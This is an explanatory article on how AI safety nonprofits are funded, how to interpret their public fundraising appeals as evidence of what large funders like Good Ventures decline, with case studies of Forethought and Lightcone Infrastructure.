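# AI safety fundraising appeals as evidence of what institutional funders decline

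## Who funds AI safety, and why organizations ask the public for money

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. AI companies and governments do part of it, and nonprofits do much of the rest. These nonprofits include research groups, think tanks, training programs, campaign groups, and the websites and offices that serve them. Few have anything to sell, so they depend on grants, and most of the grant money comes from a small number of very rich donors.

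Those donors and their advisers publish many of the grants they make but seldom the ones they decline. Between 2022 and 2026, a number of AI safety nonprofits made public appeals (posts, pages or campaigns in which an organization asks individual donors for money), and some of them named the large funders that had turned them down. A public appeal usually contains a self-reported gap, which is the shortfall the organization says it has and its explanation of why large funders do not fill it. These appeals are imperfect evidence of what institutional funders decline, because the organizations making them want money and because an organization can have good reasons to ask the public for money even when no funder has refused it.

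### How the money moves

The largest source of money for AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had roughly $10 billion more in the foundation. Good Ventures works with an adviser, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The adviser's staff look for projects, mostly through their own research, investigate them and recommend grants. Good Ventures then decides whether to fund them.

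Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures do not always agree. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), published a month before it took its current name, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it sometimes finds opportunities it considers outstanding but Good Ventures opts not to pursue. It can then take the same proposal elsewhere, since it also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. An organization that gets no grant may therefore have failed to convince Coefficient Giving's staff, or may have convinced them and been turned down by Good Ventures.

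The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs the evaluation, and donors provide the money. For most of its history, the donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve part-time evaluators, or "recommenders", took part on his behalf in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, a four-time recommender who blogs as thezvi (2026), describes the method in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Each participant draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much a further dollar is worth as the grant grows. The participants then take turns giving to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curves. These curves determine the size of each grant, and in the 2026 round totals ranged from $4,000 to more than $3 million. Recommenders have little time for each application, since Mowshowitz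 counted over 200 in that round after a first cull, against a nominal 30 hours of work per recommender.

SFF also makes speculation grants, which are quick grants made before the main round is decided. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, and receiving one guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.

There are also several smaller sources. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it in August 2026. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who use their own judgment to decide what to fund. Anyone can also post a public proposal there. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, offers a version of SFF's method to many donors at once. When two donors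 want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving that round.

The sums below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are best guesses from public information, and the 2026 column is a forecast.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No, but runs open calls for some kinds of work |
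| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund together | about $7M | $33M | Yes |

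The six funders in the table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Most of the others find their own grantees. Macroscopic does not respond to most of the proposals it receives, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. An organization can therefore have no money from nearly every large funder in the table without any of them having turned it down.

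### How much depends on one donor

At the turn of 2025, Benjamin Todd, who had just served as an SFF recommender, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. He added that an organization Good Ventures supports often gets about 80 percent of its funds from it.

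A rough update based on Manifund's figures puts Coefficient Giving's share at about 72 percent of the 2025 total and about 54 percent of what all the listed funders expect to give in 2026. The 2026 share has a wide margin of error because Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics, and because some dollars are counted twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. The OpenAI Foundation had also published no list of its AI safety grants by November 2026, and excluding its $250 million raises Coefficient's share to 62 percent.

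Coefficient's money also no longer comes entirely from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year, out of a total that Manifund puts at over $1 billion across all causes. If other donors also supplied one-fifth of Coefficient's AI safety funding in 2026, Good Ventures alone would provide around 43 percent of the field's philanthropic money. Todd's "more than half" therefore still fits Coefficient but may no longer fit Good Ventures.

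Moskovitz now also funds the alternatives. He joined SFF's 2026 main round as its second funder and is contributing $29.0 million, compared with Tallinn's $34.1 million. He is also among the first donors on Lightcone Commons. Through 2025, one could treat SFF as a second opinion from a separate funder, but only about half of the money in its 2026 main round comes from someone other than Moskovitz.

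Anthropic's stock market listing may bring a much larger change. The AI company listed its shares in the autumn of 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety rather than global health or animal welfare, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The appeals of 2022 to 2026 were made before this money became available.

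### What changed between 2022 and 2025

The field briefly had another very large donor, the FTX Foundation, which drew its money from the principals of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It became a major funder of AI safety and related causes within about a year. FTX collapsed in November 2022. That same month, Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants, which aim to protect the long-run future and include grants for AI safety. It also paused most new longtermist commitments for about a month while it decided how far to raise the bar.

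A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. Open Philanthropy's bar had to rise because more projects were competing for less money. FTX's former grantees were looking for new funders, the field had already been growing, and the fall in Meta's share price had shrunk the fortune behind Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy said that some grants it would once have made might now be smaller or not happen, so a project could fall below the bar without getting any worse. It also said that it had no crisp formula for the bar, only guidance to its staff on which requests to fund generously, which to weigh carefully and which to reject, so a grant officer could not have calculated exactly how far a project fell short.

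In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would enter no new causes in the near term. It planned to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. It said its leaders had limited time and conviction, which it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. Moskovitz discussed his own reasons in public comments, including why he wanted to stop funding the rationality community, the network of people around the online forum LessWrong.

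Five percent was a small share for Good Ventures. On the couple's fiscal 2025 giving, it would come to at most about $30 million, nearly as much as SFF's entire 2025 round, and part of it concerned animal welfare rather than AI. But a grantee that gets 80 percent of its budget from one donor loses most of its income when that donor leaves, however small a share of the donor's giving was involved.

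A grantee may get the same short email whether the funder refused the project under the higher bar after FTX or because of the exits of 2024. A below-bar refusal means that the funder judged the project less valuable than others it could fund, while a categorical exclusion rules out a whole kind of work or grantee, regardless of the project's merit. The June 2024 announcement did not list the excluded sub-causes, so outsiders had to piece them together from comments, grantees and compilations such as Todd's, which used his own categories. Some of the closed areas reopened in October 2025.

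Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said the new name reflected its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. "Open Phil" and "OP" in older appeals refer to the same organization.

### Why a nonprofit appeals to the public

Some organizations ask the public for money because a funder has refused them, and they say so in their appeals. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is on Todd's list of groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding, and he described it as facing a major shortfall.

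An organization that caps one donor's share of its budget can have a funding gap that looks, from outside, the same as one left by a funder's refusal. Open Philanthropy wrote in October 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Suppose an organization will take at most a share *s* of its budget from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures is willing to give up to that limit. Each dollar from anyone else then lets Good Ventures give another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. At a cap of one half, that is one dollar, which is about the figure Open Philanthropy gave; at a cap of one third, it is 50 cents. Such an organization is short of money because of its own rule, even though its largest funder is willing to give more.

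The cap often reflects a wish for independence, which can also lead a group to avoid a particular donor altogether. Independence matters most to policy groups, because people judge their advice partly by who pays for it. A group working on European policy benefits from having visibly European funders, and Todd noted that many think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear influenced by an American organization. The Anthropic money will raise a new concern about independence because, as The Next Web pointed out, independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' stock-market value.

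A more ordinary reason to ask the public for money is growth. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) reported that many of SFF's good applicants were growing beyond what the round could support. Todd wrote that METR, which tests how capable and how dangerous AI models are, had received no recent money from Open Philanthropy, that it had enough for the short term, and that its computing costs were rising very fast. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy refused METR, though a reader who saw only the missing grant might assume so. Large funders can also catch up with an organization's growth. FAR.AI does technical safety research, an area Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to it from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others during 2025.

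When a funder has offered to match donations, a public appeal is evidence of institutional support rather than refusal. The funder has agreed to give but has made part of its money depend on what others give, so the organization has a strong reason to appeal to the public. Open Philanthropy has occasionally offered one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) rounds also include matching pledges. Its 2026 grant list shows $775,000 outright from Tallinn for METR and a matching pledge of $1,426,000.

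An appeal is evidence that a funder declined only if a refusal prompted it, and an organization can have several of these motives at once. Lightcone lost Good Ventures as a funder after 2024. In SFF's 2026 round, it received $178,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $493,000, and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz.

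## How to establish what was refused, by whom and why

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, posted a note to correct misconceptions about what his organization funded. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that the fact that it had declined someone "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". He said most of the guesses he had seen or heard about its reasons were wrong. By his account, his team often passed over work it thought was good and important because another funder was better placed to support it or the team had other priorities that quarter.

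Muehlhauser knew the real reasons, so he could compare the guesses with them. But he gave no examples or count, and he was defending his employer, so his "most" is hard to check. His warning is still useful to anyone reading an appeal, because the reason a funder did not pay needs evidence beyond the fact that it didn't. A reader can first record who declined, when, and whether the organization applied, then work out what kind of non-funding it was, grade the evidence for the reason, and check the funder's grant database.

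### Step 1: the funder, the date and the application

When an organization writes that Open Philanthropy turned it down, Good Ventures may have made the decision. Other bodies can also make the final decision, because Coefficient Giving sends formal recommendations to its own grantmaking entity and to partners such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which do their own legal checks before approving a grant.

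In his reply to Muehlhauser, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, stressed the difference between recommending a grant and paying for it. He was an interested party, because Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support. He proposed that people stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding X". He said that a recommendation used to almost guarantee a grant, because Good Ventures almost never rejected one. If Open Philanthropy did not recommend a project, one could roughly assume that most of its staff thought it no more cost-effective than the projects they did recommend. He argued that now Good Ventures had become more selective, applicants mostly needed to know what it was likely to fund, and the opinions of Open Philanthropy's staff mattered less where they did not lead to funding.

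Muehlhauser accepted the point about wording and said his team was already changing its usage, but he disputed the history. He wrote that staff had always disagreed about which grants met the bar for funding and had never decided by majority vote. Habryka answered that until late 2023 staff had told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them considered substantially better than average. The two accounts may be compatible, since staff can disagree about marginal grants and still rarely overrule a strong consensus. If so, a refusal from before 2024 is fair evidence only that the staff did not widely regard the project as outstanding.

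Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much of the money came from Good Ventures. Habryka put its share at 95 percent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that Good Ventures supplied more than 90 percent of the money that moved because of Open Philanthropy in 2024, though he conceded that the share might be substantially lower for AI governance. Muehlhauser gave a counterexample, apparently the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a $104 million pooled fund against lead poisoning. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of the pool and that Open Philanthropy deserved half the credit for the rest. That came to about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $600 million a year from Good Ventures, so it would take three such funds to reach 5 percent.

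Taken at face value, the figures published later support Muehlhauser. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, other donors accounted for about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Coefficient Giving's reported totals put the share at around 20 percent for 2025. But "raised" may include money that donors had pledged and Open Philanthropy had not yet spent. Its total for 2024 was probably between $650 million and $700 million, so 15 percent is about $100 million. If that includes all four years of pledges to the lead fund, that fund would make up most of it, and other donors' share of the money actually spent in 2024 would be much closer to Habryka's figure.

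Neither percentage is much help to an AI safety group, because both cover all causes, including malaria and chicken welfare. More relevantly, Muehlhauser wrote that in the previous year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on global catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He said these donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, but the groups it was trying to help often got funded eventually.

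Each donor can decline most of the projects it sees even if most of those projects find a donor. Suppose Open Philanthropy shows a project to five donors who decide independently, and each accepts one project in five. Each donor declines 80 percent of what it sees, but the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Real donors share tastes, and one donor may cover only part of a budget, so the true chance of full funding would be lower. Habryka suspected that most projects Good Ventures would not take went unfunded, though he added that a success rate of 60 percent would not surprise him. A group that Good Ventures declined in 2024 lost access to the largest source of money but could still seek it from others.

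The date to record is that of the refusal, which can be a year or more before the appeal. It matters because Good Ventures' policy changed twice in sixteen months. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced the exits on 14 June 2024. Berger, who was Open Philanthropy's chief executive at the time, added that his staff would now apply a higher bar to any grant that could draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. On 1 October 2025 he wrote that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally. It would also consider some other areas case by case, including macrostrategy, the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI as a whole. An organization that wrote in the summer of 2025 that large funders had closed its field could therefore have been right when it wrote, even if the claim no longer held by the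 winter.

Whether the organization applied is often the hardest of these facts to find. Muehlhauser invited groups to apply even if they did not suit Good Ventures, because his team would pass strong proposals to other donors. No one refused a group that read about the exits and never applied, although Good Ventures' policy is the reason it has no money. It helps to record this as "did not apply, believing the field closed", because a later reader would otherwise assume that a funder had rejected the group.

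### Step 2: the kind of non-funding

An organization can lack a funder's money in seven ways, and different things would have to change before the money came.

| Kind | What happened | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The funder rules out a whole kind of work or grantee | A new policy at the funder |
| Below-bar refusal | The funder judged the project less valuable than others it could fund | A better or cheaper project, or a lower bar |
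| Legal limit | The law stops this type of funder from paying | A donor of another legal type |
| Cap on share | The funder already gives as much of the budget as the cap allows | More money from anyone else |
| Lack of grantmaker time | Nobody at the funder has looked properly | More staff, or a small donor who finds the project first |
| No application | Nobody asked the funder | A request, or an introduction where the funder takes no applications |
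| The organization's own choice | The organization does not want this funder's money | A change of mind at the organization |

The last column tests whether the funder would pay for the project if it were twice as good. If so, the refusal was below-bar. If the funder would still decline, the refusal is another kind of non-funding and gives little information about how good the project is.

Some refusals fit two rows. Good Ventures attributed its exits partly to its leaders' lack of time, which in that case produced a categorical exclusion. Berger's higher bar mixes the rows in another way. Suppose a funder requires *b* units of good per dollar and values each hour of its leaders' attention at *a* dollars. A grant of *c* dollars that takes *h* hours must produce at least *b*(*c* + *ah*) units of good. If the attention is worth $100,000, a $100,000 grant must do twice as much good per dollar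 as one that takes no attention, but a $2 million grant must do only 5 percent more. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy has published such a formula. But any rule of this sort is hardest on small organizations whose work needs a lot of explaining, and they may be told only that they fell below the bar.

Todd's December 2024 list is the best-known attempt to classify Good Ventures' non-funding. He listed work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding under one heading and work it was "not funding (or not fully funding)" for other reasons under another. The table keeps his two headings and adds the kind of non-funding that his description best fits.

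| Work | Todd's heading | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation | Stopped | Categorical exclusion |
| "Post-alignment" causes, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive growth | Stopped | Categorical exclusion |
| The rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone, SPARC, CFAR and MIRI | Stopped | Categorical exclusion |
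| High school outreach, such as Non-Trivial | Stopped | Categorical exclusion |
| Many think tanks outside the United States | Not, or not fully | The organization's own choice |
| Technical safety nonprofits, such as FAR.AI | Not, or not fully | Lack of grantmaker time |
| Political campaigns | Not, or not fully | Legal limit |
| Most agent foundations work | Not, or not fully | Below-bar refusal |
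| Nuclear security | Not, or not fully | Categorical exclusion |

"Post-alignment" causes are problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their makers intended. SPARC runs summer programs for mathematically gifted teenagers, CFAR teaches reasoning skills, and MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. For years MIRI was the best-known place to do this research, so two rows of the table could apply to the same researchers. Good Ventures might decline to fund them because of the community they belong to, or Open Philanthropy might decline because of its staff's view of the research.

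Nuclear security belongs with the exclusions, even though the reason for leaving it out was cost-effectiveness. Todd explained that it is not an official cause area because it is on average less cost-effective than funding AI work directly. That judgment covers the whole field, so even a nuclear project far better than the field's average would be ineligible. Todd himself wrote that there might be some good opportunities there.

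Grantmakers also leave gaps because they lack time, and a list of causes would not show these gaps. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was large and short of staff, so it could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. He linked the underfunding of technical safety groups to Open Philanthropy's difficulty hiring people for that area.

As an SFF recommender, Todd could see which groups applied to it for money and how strong their projects looked. He also saw demand push the round's total above $19 million, from an initial target of $5–15 million. He guessed that the groups on his list had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and judged that they faced a higher bar in the round as a result.

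He could not see how Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy reached their decisions, and he said the categories were his own. He wrote only that Open Philanthropy had put most agent foundations work below its bar "for whatever reason". For some organizations he gave no reason. He noted that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was getting no money from Open Philanthropy, but that fact alone is not enough to place the group in any row.

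### Step 3: the evidence for the reason

The best evidence is a funder's own public statement of its reason. Good Ventures announced its exits in its own name. It wrote that its decision to stop funding grantees was "not reflective of the value of their work", that it had made the decision itself rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably forgoing significant opportunities for impact. This makes an ordinary below-bar refusal very unlikely for the grantees it left in June 2024, because a funder seldom has reason to say publicly that it is giving up good work unless that is true.

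Good Ventures' announcement named no grantees or sub-causes, so confirming whether it had stopped funding a particular organization takes a second source, usually the organization itself. A public statement can also be true but incomplete. Good Ventures wrote about time and energy, and several readers suspected this was a polite way of saying that its founders did not believe in the work. In the discussion that followed, Dustin Moskovitz also named stress and political influence as constraints, which the announcement had not mentioned.

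Next comes a private message from the funder, as reported by the applicant. This is valuable evidence because the applicant has read the funder's words, but the public sees only what the applicant passes on, and the funder may have softened the message. Direct quotation is better than paraphrase. An unflattering reason deserves more trust than a flattering one, because an organization that is raising money has little motive to invent a reason that makes it look bad.

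Many applicants have no such message to report. When Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund invited proposals in 2025, it told applicants that it did not plan to give feedback on most rejected proposals, so that staff could concentrate on the most promising ones. This makes sense for the funder, but applicants have to guess why they were refused. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, was openly confused about why its own applications were refused.

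An informed third party, such as Todd or a grantmaker who has talked to colleagues at the larger funder, can sometimes supply the missing information. They usually have less at stake than the applicant and can compare many cases. But they are repeating what they heard, often without saying from whom, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a message that the applicant quotes.

The weakest evidence is a guess by the applicant or by an outsider. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, a member of Rethink Priorities, a research group, reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, funding that had supported much of the group's research over the previous 18 months. The member also guessed that the change had cost the group significant money for research on digital sentience, but called this a "speculative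 estimation", a clearer label than most fundraisers give their guesses.

Other evidence can confirm part of a guess. Berger had already named digital minds as a field that his staff wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. This confirms the exclusion on the funder's authority, but it remains a guess that Rethink Priorities would otherwise have received the money. Muehlhauser has a low opinion of outsiders' guesses, but he has confirmed that at least one was partly right. A commenter on his note had inferred from an omission that Good Ventures was unwilling to fund some conservative policy work.

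The grade applies only to the reason for a refusal. An organization may have an email proving that a funder declined but only a hunch about why.

### Step 4: the grant database

Even insiders make mistakes about what a funder has paid for, and a grant database can correct them. To show that his grantees were free to criticize AI companies, Muehlhauser shared a colleague's list of examples. Habryka questioned the inclusion of two people. One wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and the colleague checked and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. The other was from the Alignment Research Center, which Habryka supposed took no money from Open Philanthropy because it had avoided doing so for a time over conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had in fact funded it in 2022. Muehlhauser and Habryka were two of the best-informed people in the field, and both made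 mistakes about grants, which funders publish. Outsiders trying to reconstruct refusals have much less information.

Open Philanthropy described its database as showing the grants and investments it had recommended. The database contains no refusals, so it can disprove the claim that Open Philanthropy never supported an organization but cannot prove that it turned the organization down. The most useful thing to look for is a run of grants that stops. If the last one came around June 2024, it may have been an exit grant, which gives a grantee time to replace a departing funder. A run can also stop because the organization found other money or stopped asking.

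A grant may have been made even if no entry for it was published. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the organization published almost all its grants but left some out to protect grantees' safety or privacy, or because opponents could use the information against groups working on contentious political issues. Politically sensitive grantees are therefore among the most likely to be missing. A backlog could also delay an entry, and some pages covered a group of grants. Since 2023, most pages on grants to individuals have omitted names, so a search for an independent researcher will usually find nothing, even if the researcher received a grant.

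The database's largest omission in those years was money from other donors. Open Philanthropy generally left out grants it had advised other donors to make, and it acknowledged that the database was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work. If Good Ventures declined an organization and another donor then funded it on Open Philanthropy's advice, it would appear from the database that Open Philanthropy had done nothing for the organization.

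According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds now has a separate database listing the vast majority of its grants, and entries usually appear within a few months. Someone checking an appeal from the past quarter should therefore expect gaps and search more than one database.

SFF once published something closer to a record of refusals. After the 2024 round, it listed the organizations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. The list is the funder's own evidence that these organizations wanted more money than they got and narrowly missed getting it. Todd cautioned that the recommenders had put less effort into decisions at this margin, so the list is not very reliable. It also omits organizations that missed by a wide margin.

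### Forethought's appeal, step by step

Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, including the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. In late 2025 it asked the public for $3.9 million. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it already had funding for its existing budget until mid-December 2026. Of the total, $2.4 million would extend that funding to June 2027, and $1.5 million would pay for growth from about 13 full-time positions to about 16. Forethought reported in *Research on how to navigate the transition*, on Manifund, that it had raised $5.2 million over the previous 12 months.

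Forethought reported on its fundraising page that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to large donors, had evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. It was in the middle of a hiring round, had more good applicants than it had expected, and wanted the money to hire them. It mentioned no refusal there, so someone who read only that page would conclude that Forethought was raising money to grow and that no institution had turned it down.

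In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's head explained that its work was unusual, so it relied mostly on private donors, who could not easily fill so large a funding gap. A reader asked why Good Ventures had not filled it, given Coefficient Giving's endorsement. The head replied that Coefficient Giving remained excited about recommending Forethought, but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that the group was "not a good fit" for Good Ventures' specific preferences at the moment.

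So the funder to record at step 1 is Good Ventures, and the date is late 2025. It is unclear whether Forethought applied. Coefficient Giving may have sent a formal recommendation, or its staff may only have asked Good Ventures whether one would be welcome. Longview should be recorded as an endorser, but Forethought's account doesn't show whether Longview gave Forethought money from its own fund.

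The kind of non-funding is harder to determine. Coefficient Giving's staff were still urging other donors to give, which rules out a below-bar refusal by Coefficient Giving. The word "preferences" suggests a categorical exclusion, and Forethought's plans for digital rights and space governance resemble Todd's "post-alignment" causes. But Berger had announced only weeks earlier that Good Ventures would consider macrostrategy case by case, and "macrostrategy" is the head's own word for Forethought's work. If the field was no longer closed, Good Ventures may have declined Forethought for reasons unrelated to its field. The safest entry is "declined by Good Ventures, kind unknown".

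The evidence for the refusal is a private message reported by the applicant, who had no obvious motive to make it up, since the news could only put donors off. There is no evidence about the reason. The head said he or she could not speak to Good Ventures' thinking, only that it had not changed Coefficient Giving's decision to recommend the group elsewhere. In a second account, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher and Manifund regrantor, wrote under Forethought's proposal that Open Philanthropy could not give to the group directly, "for various reasons that I don't think are particularly important", but endorsed it. "Could not" suggests a rule, which would fit an exclusion, but Nanda did not say what the rule was and was passing on what grantmakers had said. He also thought the gap was far from critical, because the group had a comfortable reserve and wanted to grow fast.

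A search of the grant database for Forethought could mislead. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* records a grant of £278,488 (about $349,000) to the Forethought Foundation, an earlier organization with a similar name that promoted academic research on how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible. That grant is not evidence that Good Ventures ever supported the present Forethought. An empty result would not show whether Coefficient Giving helped, because other donors may have given on its advice without leaving an entry under Forethought's name.

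## Rationalist community infrastructure

Forethought could tell its donors only that Good Ventures had declined. Donors to Lightcone Infrastructure know much more about Good Ventures' reasons because Dustin Moskovitz discussed them publicly with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. Readers can therefore check a fundraiser's account of a refusal against the funder's own.

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley. Lighthaven was a hotel that Lightcone bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. Habryka calls this work infrastructure because other groups use it to publish and meet. Some also get grants through SFF's method, which uses software that Lightcone helped build.

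The FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF once supplied most of Lightcone's money. When FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. During 2023, Lightcone shrank from an $8 million organization to a $3 million one. In an appeal that June, Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million and wrote that funding had been tight since FTX's collapse.

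### The exit grant of 2023

In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone as general support over two years. Lightcone could spend it on LessWrong, the shared offices it then ran, or anything else. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work.

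Open Philanthropy had therefore started to withdraw before Good Ventures announced its exits in June 2024. Open Philanthropy published no reason for the exit grant. Habryka said that after six months of delays, its staff told him without warning that they wanted to fund only LessWrong. He said they had not asked what the other projects would cost, and his best guess was that they had never seriously considered them. He also had the impression that they thought his work on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone ran, was a waste of time and money.

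Part of this may simply be because another funder was a more obvious source of money. Another forum user pointed out that Jaan Tallinn was the natural person to pay for software that helped him give his money away, and Habryka conceded that this was not a crazy view for Open Philanthropy to take. Muehlhauser's team also often left good work to better-placed funders.

The timing of Open Philanthropy's withdrawal matters to anyone deciding whether to give to Lightcone. Open Philanthropy was still funding LessWrong in 2023, and Good Ventures' later policy is enough to explain why it stopped. But Open Philanthropy's staff had already withdrawn support for Lightcone's other work, including Lighthaven, and nobody has shown that their reasons were unrelated to merit.

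### The appeal of November 2024

In *the lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka asked the public for about $3 million. He wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. By his account, Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for any project that did "almost any amount" of rationality community building, even if that was a small part of its work and there was a strong case for funding the rest. He found the exact boundaries confusing and thought they were still being worked out, but Lightcone seemed to him "solidly out".

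He also explained why other funders could not fill the gap. The table shows that their reasons differ a good deal, and it includes two developments from 2025.

| Funder | What happened | Kind of non-funding |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Collapsed in November 2022 | None: the funder no longer exists |
| Open Philanthropy, for work other than LessWrong | Made an exit grant in 2023 | Unknown, possibly a below-bar refusal |
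| Good Ventures, for all of Lightcone | Stopped accepting recommendations | Categorical exclusion |
| SFF | Still gives, but less than its evaluators' opinions would suggest | Partial: conflicts of interest and a debt |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Lightcone never applied, because Habryka helped run the fund | No application |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects | Lightcone had not applied by 2024 but received a grant in 2025 | None so far, though Habryka expected no second grant |
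| Grant programs of AI companies and the British research agency ARIA | Pay for research and not for the services researchers use | Categorical exclusion |

Lightcone could receive a modest grant from SFF even if the recommenders thought highly of it. Habryka wrote that about half of SFF's recommenders had historically recused themselves from Lightcone's application because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn and a related fund had also put up $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any future recommendation until the withheld amounts totaled $1.29 million. If recommenders control equal budgets, the recusals and the withholding together leave Lightcone with a quarter of what it would otherwise get.

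Good Ventures caused only part of the $3 million gap. After counting Lighthaven's income, Habryka forecast an ordinary shortfall of $1.9 million for the year. Most of the rest was a $1 million interest payment on the campus, which Lightcone had postponed during the disruption after FTX's collapse.

Habryka had said that raising less than $2 million would probably mean closing or making very deep cuts. When the campaign ended on 19 January 2025, Lightcone had raised just over $2.1 million, and he expected another $100,000 to $200,000. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund helped cover the interest payment later that year.

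### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz gave his reasons in June 2024, in the forum discussion of Good Ventures' announcement. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, and readers have to identify them from the replies.

Moskovitz wrote that he had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but his impression of a project when he made the grant had not reliably predicted what he would later object to. He said he could not know everyone in the community, had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust it by default, and did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. Habryka had complained that the new policy worked more like a blacklist than a choice of fewer priorities. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to cut back the areas that were causing problems.

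He wrote that he preferred to "leave potential value on the table" and no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

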